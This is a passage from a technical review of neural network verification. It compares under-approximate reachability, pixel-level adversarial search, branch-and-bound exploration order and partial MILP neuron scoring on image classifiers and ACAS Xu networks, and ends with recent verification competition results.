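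A third useful number is the error in the smallest margin. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, and it is negative for a misclassified input. Both the exact and the fast method can compute the smallest margin from the vertices they store. The fast method's value can never be below the true one, and the difference would show how much it overestimates the margin even on safe images, where the miss rate is uninformative.

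These numbers would need to be compared with results from simple methods, such as running the network on the eight corners of the box, or spending the same five seconds on random inputs or a gradient attack. The 2021 competition made this kind of comparison in its scoring. A tool earned 10 points for finding a violation that random tests and simple attacks had missed, but only 1 point for one they had found.

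Yang and colleagues claim an advantage over testing individual inputs because the fast method's reachable set is "wider than usual numerical execution", but they report no experiment that compares the two approaches given the same running time. Their attack experiments on CIFAR-10 and VGG16, a larger image network, show that the fast method can find violations, but they don't measure how many it misses.

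Another control could test the gradient ranking by having the fast method select the same number of neurons at random, with the same rule for discarding branches. If the miss rate stayed the same, the speed would come from keeping fewer pieces, and the ranking would add nothing.

### Networks trained to resist attacks

Yang and colleagues also used reachability analysis to compare four ways of training a CIFAR-10 network. One network had normal training, and the others used these defences:

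- PGD adversarial training trains the network on images that a PGD attack has altered.
- Distillation trains a second network to imitate the softened class probabilities of a first one.
- TRADES adds a penalty when the network's prediction changes between an image and a slightly altered copy.

The test covers all the test images of planes that were classified correctly. For each image, Yang and colleagues varied the most sensitive pixel with ε = 1 and computed the largest change in the output. They rescaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and drew each change as a line segment from the original pair of scores to the altered pair. The average lengths were:

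| Training | Average change | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| normal | 0.040 | 0.031 |
| PGD adversarial training | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| distillation | 0.034 | 0.025 |
| TRADES | 0.010 | 0.006 |

PGD training reduced the average change by 70%, TRADES by 75%, and distillation by only 15%. The small effect of distillation is probably not due to chance. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images of planes. If each network classified about 800 of them correctly, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.0014, while the difference itself is 0.006.

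The result agrees with earlier findings that distillation can give a false sense of security. Distillation makes gradients less useful to an attacker, so gradient attacks fail even though misclassified inputs still exist nearby. Exact reachability analysis is a good way to expose this because it does not use gradients to explore the box. The fast method uses gradients to rank neurons, so a defence that distorts gradients could also distort its results. Yang and colleagues do not say which method they used here. If they used the fast one, the lengths may underestimate the largest changes, and by different amounts for different networks.

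A smaller change in output also doesn't always mean a safer classification. Suppose the score for "plane" leads by 0.10 on one network and by 0.005 on another. Reducing the lead by 0.04 doesn't change the first network's prediction, but reducing it by only 0.01 changes the second's. The share of images for which the analysis finds a misclassification would measure robustness more directly. Yang and colleagues mark these images in red in their plots but don't give the numbers.

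## Searching for violations with partial reachable sets

An under-approximation is conclusive only when it contains a violation, so it is suited to falsification, the search for an input that breaks a property. Incompleteness does less harm here than in a safety check, because a search that overlooks the worst input can still find another that breaks the property. The search is useful if it finds violations sooner than methods that need less computation, or finds violations that they miss.

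### Attacking an image one pixel at a time

Yang and colleagues use their fast method as an attack on image classifiers:

1. Take a correctly classified image, let the three colour values of one pixel vary with ε = 1, and compute the reachable sets with a relaxation factor of 0.01.
2. From these sets, determine the altered image that comes closest to the decision boundary, where another class would tie with the correct one.
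3. Repeat the analysis on that altered image with another pixel.
4. Stop when the network misclassifies the image or the time runs out.

Analysing the pixels one at a time avoids the face lattice's main limitation. Ten colour pixels analysed together form a box with about a billion vertices, while ten separate one-pixel boxes have only 80 in total. However, the search is greedy. If a neuron switches on only when two pixels are both bright, changing either pixel alone may leave the scores unchanged, in which case they give the search no guidance towards the combination.

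A step can even move the image away from the boundary, because the fast method sometimes deletes the region containing the current image, and every remaining output may then be further from a misclassification. A program can prevent this by keeping the current image as a candidate, but Yang and colleagues do not mention doing this.

They attacked 400 CIFAR-10 images and 200 ImageNet images. The ImageNet classifier was VGG16, which has 138 million parameters. They varied the number of pixels the attack could change and counted the misclassified images. Changing a few pixels was enough to cause misclassifications on CIFAR-10. The attack had to change more pixels on VGG16, which they attribute to the network's larger inputs and greater depth. One pixel is 1/1,024 of a CIFAR-10 image but 1/50,176 of a VGG16 input.

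The analysis took about 2 seconds per pixel on the CIFAR-10 network and about 25 seconds on VGG16. Trying every pixel once would take 34 minutes for a CIFAR-10 image and two weeks for a VGG16 image, so it matters a lot which pixels the attack tries. Yang and colleagues do not explain how it chooses them.

The VGG16 test shows that the shortcut can run on a large network in a reasonable time, but not that it is a good attack, because the only results are success curves for the method itself. As in their other tests, Yang and colleagues did not compare it with gradient attacks, random inputs or randomly selected neurons given the same running time.

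The paper cites two suitable competitors: the one-pixel attack, which uses an evolutionary search, and SparseFool, which looks for misclassifications that need only a few changed pixels. Trying random colours would also be a serious competitor, since each step searches only three dimensions and two seconds is enough to run a small network many times. A common test set for VGG16 is now available too. Kaulen and colleagues report that the 2025 verification competition included VGG16 problems ranging from single-pixel changes to changes in all 150,528 input values.

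### How UR4NNV follows a random branch

UR4NNV, the tool of Liang and colleagues, uses random choice instead of the gradient ranking. Each run follows a single random path through the splits and checks the one output polytope at the end. The tool repeats this until it finds a violation or reaches a limit on time or runs. Liang and colleagues describe their work as the first to verify neural networks by under-approximation, but Yang and colleagues had already used that term in 2021 for their own method, which they applied to falsification.

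UR4NNV stores a polytope as a plain list of vertices and handles the neurons of a layer one after another. When a neuron has both positive and negative vertices, the tool chooses a side at random:

- To keep the positive piece, it leaves the positive vertices in place and replaces each negative vertex with a point on the neuron's hyperplane.
- To keep the negative piece, it sets the neuron's coordinate to zero at each negative vertex and replaces each positive vertex with a point on the hyperplane.

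For each vertex it has to replace, the tool draws a segment to every vertex on the other side of the hyperplane and records where the segment crosses it. It then picks one crossing to replace each vertex. It picks the first at random and each later one as far as possible from the points already chosen.

Suppose the line x₁ = 0 cuts the square with corners (±1, ±1), and the tool keeps the positive half. The segments from (−1, −1) to the two kept corners cross the line at (0, −1) and (0, 0), and those from (−1, 1) cross it at (0, 0) and (0, 1). If the tool first picks (0, −1) for the lower corner, the farthest option from it for the upper corner is (0, 1), and the tool keeps the whole half. If it first picks (0, 0), it again adds (0, 1), but the result covers only three quarters of the half.

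UR4NNV can therefore lose reachable outputs by discarding one piece or shrinking the other. The outputs it keeps are all reachable, because the replacement points and their weighted averages belong to the original polytope.

In return, the number of vertices never grows. For an ACAS Xu network, the list stays at 32 vertices through all the layers, and each cut requires at most 16 × 16 = 256 segments. A face lattice can gain vertices at every cut and also has to store the faces between them. UR4NNV still starts with every vertex of the input box, so it cannot handle whole images either.

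Liang and colleagues do not describe how to recover the input that causes a violation, but the backtracking method from the face-lattice work would also work here. Each replacement point divides a segment at a known fraction, so dividing the corresponding input segment at the same fraction gives the matching input point.

Random choices become ineffective when many cuts isolate a violation. If only one linear region is unsafe and k cuts separate it from the rest, a run with fair coin tosses reaches it with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. The chance that at least one of a thousand runs reaches it is at most about 62% for k = 10 and 0.1% for k = 20.

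### Results on collision-avoidance networks

Liang and colleagues tested UR4NNV on 44 ACAS Xu tasks, each consisting of a network and a safety property. Property 2 accounts for 36 of them. It concerns a distant and much slower intruder, and requires that "clear of conflict" never receive the highest of the five scores. The exact tools in the comparison were Reluplex, its successor Marabou, and NNV with exact star sets:

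| Tool | Tasks settled | Violations found | Total time for property 2 | Time limit per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 41 | 40 | 194,478 s | 12 hours |
| Marabou | 44 | 43 | 43,892 s | not stated |
| NNV, exact star sets | 38 | 37 | 403,472 s | 12 hours |
| UR4NNV | 39 | 39 | 1,027 s | 1 minute |

UR4NNV found 39 of the 43 known violations, two more than exact star sets and four fewer than Marabou. Each exact tool also proved one network safe, which UR4NNV cannot do.

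The running times make UR4NNV look better than it is. NNV did not settle six of the property 2 tasks. If all six ran to the 12-hour limit, they account for 64% of its total time, whereas a failed UR4NNV run takes one minute. Liang and colleagues also ran UR4NNV 20 times on each task and counted a success if any run found a violation. Under this rule, a tool that finds a violation in only 10% of its runs would still succeed on a task 88% of the time.

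UR4NNV is more convincing as a first step before exact analysis. Running it first and giving Marabou only the tasks it left unsettled reduced the total time from 52,515 to 10,861 seconds. Doing the same with Reluplex saved 77% of the time, and with exact star sets 88%.

A simpler first step, testing the network on sample inputs, would probably have saved more. Das, Mohalik and colleagues searched the same family of networks using only such tests in *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021). Their tool, FFN, turns the property into a score to maximise or minimise, then draws 150 random inputs from the box. If none violates the property, FFN narrows the range of one or more input variables to keep the inputs with the best scores and exclude the rest. It repeats this until it finds a violation, the box becomes tiny or 60 seconds have passed.

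FFN found violations of property 2 on 33 of the 36 networks in all 100 runs. Its average times for these 33 networks total about 8 seconds on an ordinary Intel i5 processor. UR4NNV found violations on 32 networks and took 1,027 seconds on a 16-core machine, including its unsuccessful runs. The difference in time is far too large to be due to the hardware.

Properties 3 and 4 are very weak tests of a search method, because FFN found a violation of each with a single random input. They account for six of UR4NNV's 39 successes. FFN also found a violation of property 7 on network 1-9, though in fewer than 90% of its runs. UR4NNV found none there in 20 attempts.

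Even exact analysis can be faster than UR4NNV. Das and colleagues also timed nnenum, a complete verifier based on star sets, which took about 168 seconds in total on the same 33 networks. The slow exact tools that UR4NNV was compared with were therefore weak baselines.

Having only five inputs favours sampling, which becomes less reliable as the number of inputs grows. UR4NNV also becomes impractical with many inputs because each additional input doubles the length of its vertex list. To justify the extra work of computing sets, Liang and colleagues would need to show problems on which UR4NNV finds violations that directed sampling misses when given the same amount of time.

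### Which side to keep

Liang and colleagues also compared several rules for choosing a side and ordering the neurons. They took ten tasks on which UR4NNV had already found violations and ran every version 20 times on each, for 200 runs per version:

| Side kept at a cut | Order of neurons | Successful runs out of 200 | Successes on network 5-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | as stored | 85 | 20 of 20 |
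| always positive | random | 181 | 8 of 20 |
| positive if it contains the flattened negative piece, otherwise random | random | 128 | 6 of 20 |
| always positive | largest positive values first | 79 | 0 of 20 |
| positive if it contains the flattened negative piece, otherwise random | largest positive values first | 79 | 0 of 20 |

Always keeping the positive piece and ordering the neurons at random worked best. On five networks where the fully random choice of piece never succeeded, this version succeeded in at least 14 of 20 runs.

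One reason to prefer the positive side is that discarding the negative piece sometimes loses no outputs. A ReLU flattens the negative piece onto the hyperplane, and the flattened piece can lie entirely within the positive one. In the two-neuron triangle from the first section, however, keeping the positive side at both neurons leaves only the small triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the search can never reach (2, 0) or (0, 2). A similar loss may explain why, on network 5-4, the random choice of side succeeded in every run and the positive rule in fewer than half.

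The order of the neurons mattered at least as much as the side. With the positive rule, changing from a random order to "largest positive values first" reduced successes from 181 to 79. When both the side and the order follow fixed rules, repeated runs take nearly the same path, and only the replacement points vary. With a random order, the early cuts can change which neurons are still unstable later, so each run can reach a different part of the network.

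The experiment never combines a random side with a random order, so it cannot completely separate the two effects. It also never ranks neurons by gradient. Whether the ranking of Yang and colleagues would do better than random selection is still untested.

### What the confidence level measures

When UR4NNV finds no violation, it runs the network on random inputs as a final check. If these also satisfy the property, it reports that the property holds with a certain confidence:

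confidence = (sampled outputs inside the convex hull) / (all sampled outputs).

The convex hull is the smallest convex set containing all the output polytopes from the runs. In tests by Liang and colleagues, the confidence approached 80% for property 1 on network 1-2, but was about 40% for property 6 on network 1-1 and property 7 on network 1-9.

Property 7 is false on network 1-9, where Marabou, exact star sets and FFN all found violations. According to exact analysis, Property 6 holds on network 1-1. UR4NNV gave the two properties about the same confidence, so its confidence figure is not the probability that a property holds.

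The convex hull is part of the problem because it includes outputs that no run has examined and outputs that no input can produce. Suppose UR4NNV analyses the two-neuron layer and its runs find only the two spikes, from (0, 0) to (2, 0) and from (0, 0) to (0, 2). The hull of the spikes is the triangle between them, which contains every reachable output, so the confidence is 100% even though no run has examined the piece where both neurons are active. If outputs with both values above 0.45 are forbidden, that piece contains violations. The inputs that cause them make up only 0.11% of the input set, so 100 random inputs would miss them about nine times out of ten.

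The hull is more meaningful when the set of allowed outputs is convex, as it is for property 1, which only limits a single score. If all the polytopes are safe, their hull is safe too, so every sampled output inside it is allowed. But UR4NNV has already run the network on the sampled inputs and found them all safe, including those whose outputs lie outside the hull. The sampling bound described earlier applies directly to these inputs, without the hull.

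More runs can only enlarge the hull, so the confidence rises as runs are added, even if a violation exists. Liang and colleagues call this confidence a preliminary reference and recommend UR4NNV mainly for falsification. SobolBox, a sampling tool in the 2025 competition, also reports a property as satisfied when its search finds no violation, an answer its description calls "high-confidence but unsound". It came last of the seven tools under the competition's scoring, which heavily penalizes wrong answers.

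### Visiting the most suspicious branches first

Newer work uses bounds on the output to decide where to search. Branch and bound splits a problem at a neuron, as exact reachability does, but computes a quick over-approximation for each branch before splitting it further. If the bound proves a branch safe, the program does not split it again. The remaining branches go into a queue, which a basic program processes in order of arrival.

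ABONN, the tool that Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, visits the branches most likely to contain a violation first. It gives each unsettled branch the score

λ × depth / K + (1 − λ) × p / p_min,

where depth is the number of splits so far, K is the number of ReLUs, p is the branch's negative bound on the safety margin and p_min is the reference value that scales it. A deep branch scores higher because its bound contains less approximation error, so a negative value is more likely to be real. A more negative p also raises the score. With the default λ = 0.5 and a network of 4,852 neurons, 20 splits add only 0.002 to the score, so the bound has much more influence than the depth.

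ABONN adds a bonus to the scores of branches it has explored less, so that a misleading score does not keep the search in one part of the tree. On one CIFAR-10 network, it settled 106 of 115 problems within 1,000 seconds each, while searching in the basic order settled 27. Both versions used the same bounds and rule for choosing neurons, so the difference comes from the order of the search. On two small networks for handwritten digits, ABONN settled 149 problems and the basic order settled 154.

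Members of the same group tested how much randomness helps. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, compare two versions of a tool called Oliva. The greedy version always follows the branch with the higher score. The other imitates simulated annealing: it often chooses between branches at random early in the search and relies more on the scores later. These are the numbers of problems that each version settled:

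| Network | Problems | Basic order | Greedy | Partly random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, base | 173 | 42 | 154 | 159 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 143 | 33 | 92 | 87 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 196 | 40 | 131 | 112 |
| Digits, two layers | 100 | 96 | 95 | 99 |
| Digits, four layers | 78 | 65 | 67 | 53 |

Most of the improvement comes from the scores. The greedy version settled 539 of the 690 problems, the partly random one 510 and the basic order 276. The partly random version still settled 11 problems that the greedy one did not. Repeated runs with different random seeds also found violations that ABONN missed, including one it failed to find even when it ran past the time limit.

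Both papers report better results than α,β-CROWN on the CIFAR-10 networks, but this is weak evidence against that tool. The researchers ran their experiments on an eight-core machine, while the developers of α,β-CROWN chose a machine with a graphics processor for the competition.

ABONN and Oliva change only the order in which they visit branches. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses counterexamples to guide the choice of which neuron to split next. In all three methods, a poor choice slows the search but cannot make it miss a violation, because the program keeps each branch until it has resolved it.

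The fast method of Yang and colleagues could use the same kind of bound to decide which half to delete. In the earlier two-neuron network, y = 1 + h₁ − 4h₂ must stay positive, and the vertex rule deletes the corner that contains the violation. On the larger side of the second neuron's cut, h₂ is zero, so y is at least 1 and that side is safe. On the corner side, the lower bound is −1. A program that compared these bounds would delete the safe side, keep the corner and find the violation, even though the gradient ranking gave the second neuron a score of zero.

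## Relaxing the less important neurons instead of discarding branches

The fast method of Yang and colleagues can miss violations because it deletes one branch whenever an unselected neuron cuts a piece. A program can instead keep both branches inside a single, slightly larger set, which gives an over-approximation that can prove safety.

### The triangle bound

Suppose the weighted sum z of an unstable neuron ranges from l to u, with l < 0 < u. On a graph, the neuron's output h = max(0, z) runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). The triangle with these three corners contains the whole curve, and three inequalities describe it:

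h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

No smaller convex set contains the curve. The upper side of the triangle meets the curve at both ends and is furthest from it at z = 0, where the gap is u|l|/(u − l). If z ranges from −1 to 1, this gap is 0.5.

Replacing every unstable ReLU with its triangle relaxation makes all the constraints linear. Two linear programs then give lower and upper bounds on an output score, however many pieces the exact reachable set has. *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* uses the same idea to produce one output set where exact analysis can produce on the order of 2ⁿ.

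The triangle bounds can be exact. In the earlier two-neuron network, y = 1 + h₁ − 4h₂ must stay positive, and the fast method gave a minimum of 1. The triangle bounds give the true minimum, −1, at the corner (1, 1). If we replace the 4 with any positive number a, they give 1 − a/2, which is also exact, so they prove safety for every a below 2. The rate-of-change test proved safety only for a below about 1.73. The bounds are exact in these cases because the worst input puts the second neuron's weighted sum at the top of its range, where the triangle meets the curve.

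The relaxation can also be too loose. For the two-neuron layer from the first section, it gives the large triangle, which contains the point (1, 1). If outputs with both values above 0.8 are forbidden, this point is a spurious violation. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) discusses this problem for whole networks. Relaxing each ReLU separately limits how tight the final bounds can be, even though the triangle relaxation is the best convex bound for a single ReLU. Salman and colleagues named this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

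### The other "relaxation factor"

NNV's approximate mode uses triangle bounds. According to the *Star Set Reachability* page of VeriVITAL's NNV documentation, this mode adds one variable and the triangle's three inequalities to the star set for each unstable neuron, so it always has a single set.

A triangle is only as tight as its range from l to u, and finding the exact range over a star set takes two linear programs. In their 2020 work on convolutional networks, Tran and colleagues first estimated all the ranges quickly so that fewer neurons needed linear programs. In 2021, Tran and colleagues added a relaxation factor to NNV, unrelated to that of Yang and colleagues, which lets it skip some of the linear programs and use looser bounds for those neurons.

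*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026), which uses NNV, states that the relaxed set contains the approximate set, which contains the exact set. When NNV's relaxation factor is 0, the relaxed and approximate sets are the same. No value of the factor gives the exact set, because the triangle approximations remain.

### Encoding a few neurons exactly

A program can tighten the relaxed set by treating some neurons exactly. It gives each of these neurons a switch s, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive, and uses four constraints:

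h ≥ z,  h ≥ 0,  h ≤ u·s,  h ≤ z − l(1 − s).

With s = 1, the fourth constraint becomes h ≤ z, so h equals z and z cannot be negative. With s = 0, the third becomes h ≤ 0, so h is zero and z cannot be positive. A linear program in which some variables, such as s, must be whole numbers is called a mixed-integer linear program (MILP).

If s may take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints describe the triangle again. The two upper limits on h are equal at s = (z − l)/(u − l), where both give the triangle's upper side. One model can therefore include both kinds of neuron, and the program only has to choose which switches must be whole numbers. Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, call this a partial MILP and describe a neuron with a whole-number switch as "opened".

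Opening one neuron is enough to remove the spurious violation from the two-neuron layer:

| Neurons opened | Linear programs at most | Largest value both outputs can reach together |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| one | 2 | 0.8 |
| both | 4 | 0.5 |

When the first neuron is opened, h₁ can exceed 0.8 only if x₁ does. Since x₁ + x₂ is at most 1 on the input triangle, x₂ is then below 0.2, and the second neuron's triangle keeps h₂ below 0.8, which proves the property. The fast method also examines two pieces when it selects one neuron in this example, but its result does not prove the property.

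### The layer-by-layer procedure

Liao and colleagues do not build one large model for the output. They compute a range for every neuron in turn:

1. Start at the first layer, where interval arithmetic gives exact ranges for a box of inputs.
2. For each neuron t in the next layer, choose the K earlier neurons that matter most to t.
3. Open those K neurons, relax the other unstable ones, and have an optimisation program, Gurobi, find the smallest and largest weighted sums that t can have.
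4. Use these ranges to build tighter triangles for the layers that follow.

Once the solver has fixed all K switches, a linear program remains, so each bound requires solving at most 2^K linear programs, which is 1,024 for K = 10 and about a million for K = 20. The number of bounds grows in proportion to the number of neurons, and the software can compute the bounds for a whole layer in parallel. Splitting at every unstable neuron could instead produce 2^N cases for a network with N neurons.

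Gurobi can usually rule out most of the combinations. Liao and colleagues measured this on a network for handwritten digits with 100 neurons per layer. They computed ranges for the third layer and recorded the average width u − l:

| Neurons opened | Time | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 s | 1.76 |
| 10 | 22.5 s | 1.37 |
| 20 | 42.1 s | 1.15 |
| 25 | 139.9 s | 1.06 |
| 29 | 373.1 s | 1.00 |
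| 116 (all) | 3,300 s | 0.90 |

Opening 20 neurons gave 71% of the possible improvement in 1.3% of the time needed to open every neuron. Beyond about 25 neurons, the exponential growth in running time is visible. Opening fewer neurons works better than stopping a full MILP early. In a deeper layer, partial MILP with six neurons opened reached an average width of 2.80 in 21 seconds, while a full MILP with a time limit needed 407 seconds.

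Because later models are larger, Liao and colleagues open fewer neurons as they go deeper. In fully connected networks, they open at least 48 for each neuron in the second layer, 21 in the third, 11 in the fourth and 6 in the fifth, then 14 for each output. Opening more neurons early is worthwhile because tighter ranges in the second layer made the ranges in the third much tighter.

### Scoring neurons by weight and range

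With so few neurons opened, the result depends heavily on which ones they are. The ideal score for a neuron is the amount by which opening it lowers the computed maximum of the target t. Calculating this directly would require solving a separate MILP for each candidate, so practical rules estimate it. The formulas below are for a maximum, with signs reversed for a minimum.

A simple rule by Huang and colleagues considers only the layer just before the target. It gives neuron j the score

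|Wⱼₜ| (uⱼ − lⱼ),

where Wⱼₜ is the weight from j to t. A neuron scores high if its weighted sum varies a lot and its connection to the target is strong. The rule ignores the sign of the weight, which matters because only the upper side of the triangle is inaccurate. If Wⱼₜ is negative, maximising t pushes hⱼ down to the lower boundary of its triangle, which is the ReLU itself. Opening j then changes nothing, however high its score.

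Liao and colleagues also adapted two rules that branch-and-bound verifiers use to decide where to split, BaB-SR and FSB. Both work backwards from the target. A neuron in the layer before t has influence λⱼ = Wⱼₜ, and a neuron i one layer earlier has

λᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ rⱼ λⱼ,  where rⱼ = uⱼ/(uⱼ − lⱼ).

The factor rⱼ is the slope of the triangle's upper side. It is 1 for a neuron that is always active and 0 for one that is always inactive. Without biases, both rules give the score

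max(0, λᵢ) × uᵢ|lᵢ|/(uᵢ − lᵢ),

which is the neuron's influence times the largest gap in its triangle. With a bias bᵢ, BaB-SR uses

|rᵢ lᵢ max(0, λᵢ) + max(0, λᵢbᵢ) − rᵢλᵢbᵢ|,

and FSB replaces max(0, λᵢbᵢ) with min(0, λᵢbᵢ).

These scores take the sign into account, but they do not depend on where in its range each neuron is when the target reaches its maximum. Liao and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chain in which neuron i feeds neuron j with weight v, and j feeds the target with weight w. The weighted sum of i ranges from −1 to 1, and the range of j is symmetric about zero, so both slopes are 1/2:

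| Weights | Actual effect of opening i | Backpropagated score |
|---|---|---|
| opposite signs | 0 | 0 |
| both positive | between 0 and vw/4 | vw/4 |
| both negative | between 0 and vw/2 | vw/4 |

If v and w are both −2, the score is always 1, but the actual effect can be anything from 0 to 2. When j is well below zero at the maximum, a small change in i cannot switch it on, so opening i has no effect and the score is too high. When j is well above zero, the change passes through in full instead of being halved by the slope, so the score is too low.

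### Scoring with the relaxed solution

Solution-aware scoring, the new rule of Liao and colleagues, first solves one linear program with every unstable neuron relaxed. The solution gives each neuron a weighted sum z* and an output h*. The output may lie above the true ReLU value, and the rule measures how much the target gains from this error. For a neuron j just before the target, the score is

Wⱼₜ (hⱼ* − ReLU(zⱼ*)).

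For a neuron i one layer earlier, the rule follows the correction through the network:

1. Opening i lowers its output by δ = hᵢ* − ReLU(zᵢ*).
2. The weighted sum of each neuron j in the next layer changes by Δⱼ = −Wᵢⱼδ.
3. The output of j changes by rⱼΔⱼ if Wⱼₜ is positive, because hⱼ is then on the triangle's upper side. If Wⱼₜ is negative, hⱼ follows the ReLU and changes by ReLU(zⱼ* + Δⱼ) − ReLU(zⱼ*).
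4. The score is the resulting fall in the target, −Σⱼ Wⱼₜ × (change in hⱼ).

Liao and colleagues prove that this score never understates the effect of opening a neuron:

0 ≤ actual effect ≤ solution-aware score.

The proof changes the relaxed solution only in the ways listed above. The new values satisfy the constraints of the model in which i is open, so the maximum in that model is at least the corrected target value. Opening i therefore lowers the maximum by at most the score.

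A neuron with a score of zero is thus not worth opening on its own, but the proposition does not cover groups of neurons. After the solver opens the first few neurons, the maximum may move to a different point, where other neurons' errors matter more.

### Comparing the rules on a CIFAR-10 network

Liao and colleagues compared the rules on CNN-B-Adv, a convolutional CIFAR-10 network with 16,634 ReLU neurons and about two million parameters. They opened between 0 and 30 neurons for each target in the fourth layer and measured the average width of the computed ranges. To reach the same accuracy on one image,

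- solution-aware scoring needed 10 neurons where FSB needed 22, and
- solution-aware scoring needed 4 neurons where Huang's rule needed 24.

Random selection gave the widest ranges. Increasing the number of neurons from 10 to 22 raises the worst-case number of linear programs from 1,024 to about 4.2 million.

The difference in running time is smaller, because many of the neurons FSB selects hardly affect the bound and hardly slow the solver. When Liao and colleagues computed bounds for an output score, solution-aware scoring was still faster than FSB at every level of accuracy. Huang's rule levelled off at poor accuracy in that test because it can open neurons only in the layer just before the target.

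On a second image, FSB needed about three times as many neurons as solution-aware scoring. Liao and colleagues report a similar pattern for other images, but their detailed comparison covers only one network, so the ratios may differ on other networks.

A score that helps choose which neurons to open can still give a slow order for branching on them. In a further test, Liao and colleagues fixed the 45 opened neurons and changed only the order in which Gurobi branched on them. Reaching the same bound took 252 seconds with Gurobi's own order, 251 with the FSB order and 448 with the solution-aware order. With 60 neurons, the solution-aware order took 971 seconds, compared with 281 for the FSB order. They attribute the slowdown to solution-aware scores being accurate only for the branch that contains the relaxed solution.

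### What carries over to gradient ranking

These experiments are the most direct evidence on whether neuron scoring works, but they do not test the gradient ranking of Yang and colleagues. They also measure how much a bound tightens rather than whether a search finds a violation.

The use of slopes does carry over. BaB-SR and FSB multiply by the slope r, which lies strictly between 0 and 1 for every unstable neuron. Unlike the gradient, they therefore don't automatically assign zero to neurons that are inactive at the reference input.

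In the two-neuron network, the gradient ranking selected the wrong neuron. Huang's rule gives the first neuron a score of 4 and the second 16. BaB-SR and FSB give the first neuron zero and the second a positive score. With any of these rules, the fast method would have split the second neuron fully and found the violation.

Solution-aware scoring, the best rule in the experiments, would not have helped. It gives both neurons a score of zero because the relaxed minimum of −1 is already exact and opening a neuron cannot improve it. For partial MILP, a score of zero means that the triangle is accurate enough at the relaxed solution, not that a program can safely delete one of the neuron's branches. However, the relaxed solution lies at the input (1, 1), and running the network on that input reveals the violation.

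In the ordering test, scores from one relaxed solution worked badly across many branches. A gradient at one reference input may also work badly when the fast method applies a single ranking to every piece. Liao and colleagues avoid part of this problem by choosing a new set of neurons for each target.

A bad choice of neurons also does less harm in partial MILP. It widens the range, and at worst it changes the final answer from "safe" to "unknown".

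### Hard images for branch and bound

Liao and colleagues combined partial MILP with α,β-CROWN in a verifier called Hybrid MILP. α,β-CROWN is fast because its bounds need less computation than linear programs. It keeps the upper side of each triangle but replaces the two lower sides with one line, h ≥ αz. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* describes α as an adjustable slope between 0 and 1. α,β-CROWN tunes these slopes by gradient ascent on a graphics processor. If the bounds are still inconclusive, it splits at a neuron and uses β to add the split's conditions to the bound calculation.

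This works well when the bounds quickly settle most branches. When they don't, the number of branches grows exponentially and extra time helps little. On CNN-B-Adv, raising the time limit from 30 to 2,000 seconds reduced the share of undecided images only from 22% to 20%.

Hybrid MILP runs α,β-CROWN for 10 or 30 seconds, then uses partial MILP on the images that are still undecided. The next table gives the percentage of the 100 images left undecided and the average time per image. The name of each digit network gives its number of layers and neurons per layer. Refined β-CROWN is an earlier variant that computes some of the ranges with full MILPs before branching.

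| Network | α,β-CROWN, 2,000 s limit | Refined β-CROWN | Hybrid MILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5 × 100 | 50% (1,026 s) | 13% (92 s) | 13% (46 s) |
| Digits, 5 × 200 | 46% (930 s) | 9% (80 s) | 8% (71 s) |
| Digits, 8 × 100 | 58% (1,163 s) | 21% (102 s) | 15% (61 s) |
| Digits, 8 × 200 | 54% (1,083 s) | 16% (83 s) | 8% (78 s) |
| Digits, 6 × 500 | 50% (1,002 s) | – | 10% (402 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 20% (373 s) | – | 11% (417 s) |
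| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0% (2 s) | – | 0% (2 s) |

On CNN-B-Adv, Hybrid MILP left 11% of the images undecided, compared with 20% for α,β-CROWN, in a similar average time. Every pixel could vary by 2/255, an input set far beyond what a face lattice can represent. nnenum, which computes exact reachability with star sets, left 40% undecided with the same 2,000-second limit.

Refined β-CROWN does not use solution-aware scores, yet it left only 9% to 21% of images undecided on the small digit networks. Much of the gain on these networks probably comes from computing accurate ranges for the intermediate layers, so the results are weaker evidence for neuron scoring than they appear. The scores matter more on the two larger networks, where refined β-CROWN could not run.

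Liao and colleagues chose six of the seven networks because they are hard for branch and bound. On the ResNet, which its developers had trained to be easy to verify, α,β-CROWN resolved every image in about two seconds, leaving none for partial MILP. The two methods also ran on different hardware, α,β-CROWN on a graphics processor and partial MILP on 20 processor threads.

### Current competition results

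Branch and bound remains clearly ahead in the field's annual competition, although Liao and colleagues argue that the competition has mostly used easy problems. In the 2025 regular track, α,β-CROWN scored 1,566.9, followed by NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the best tools are converging on branch-and-bound search with linear bounds computed on graphics processors.

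The 2026 competition used more benchmarks than the year before, but the results were similar. α,β-CROWN scored 2,344.0, Vibecheck 2,278.6 and PyRAT 1,813.6. Vibecheck is a new tool that its developers created in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, MILP and branch and bound. Hybrid MILP was not among the 13 entrants, so it can't be compared directly with them using these results. α,β-CROWN does use MILPs on smaller networks.

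A 2026 benchmark supports the claim that branch and bound struggles on some networks. Its proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 image problems from six networks trained for robustness, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. According to Ladner and colleagues, 5% of the runs timed out overall, and as many as 14% did on one CIFAR-10 network. The benchmark contains 60 of these problems, many chosen for being hard, and α,β-CROWN settled 38 of them.

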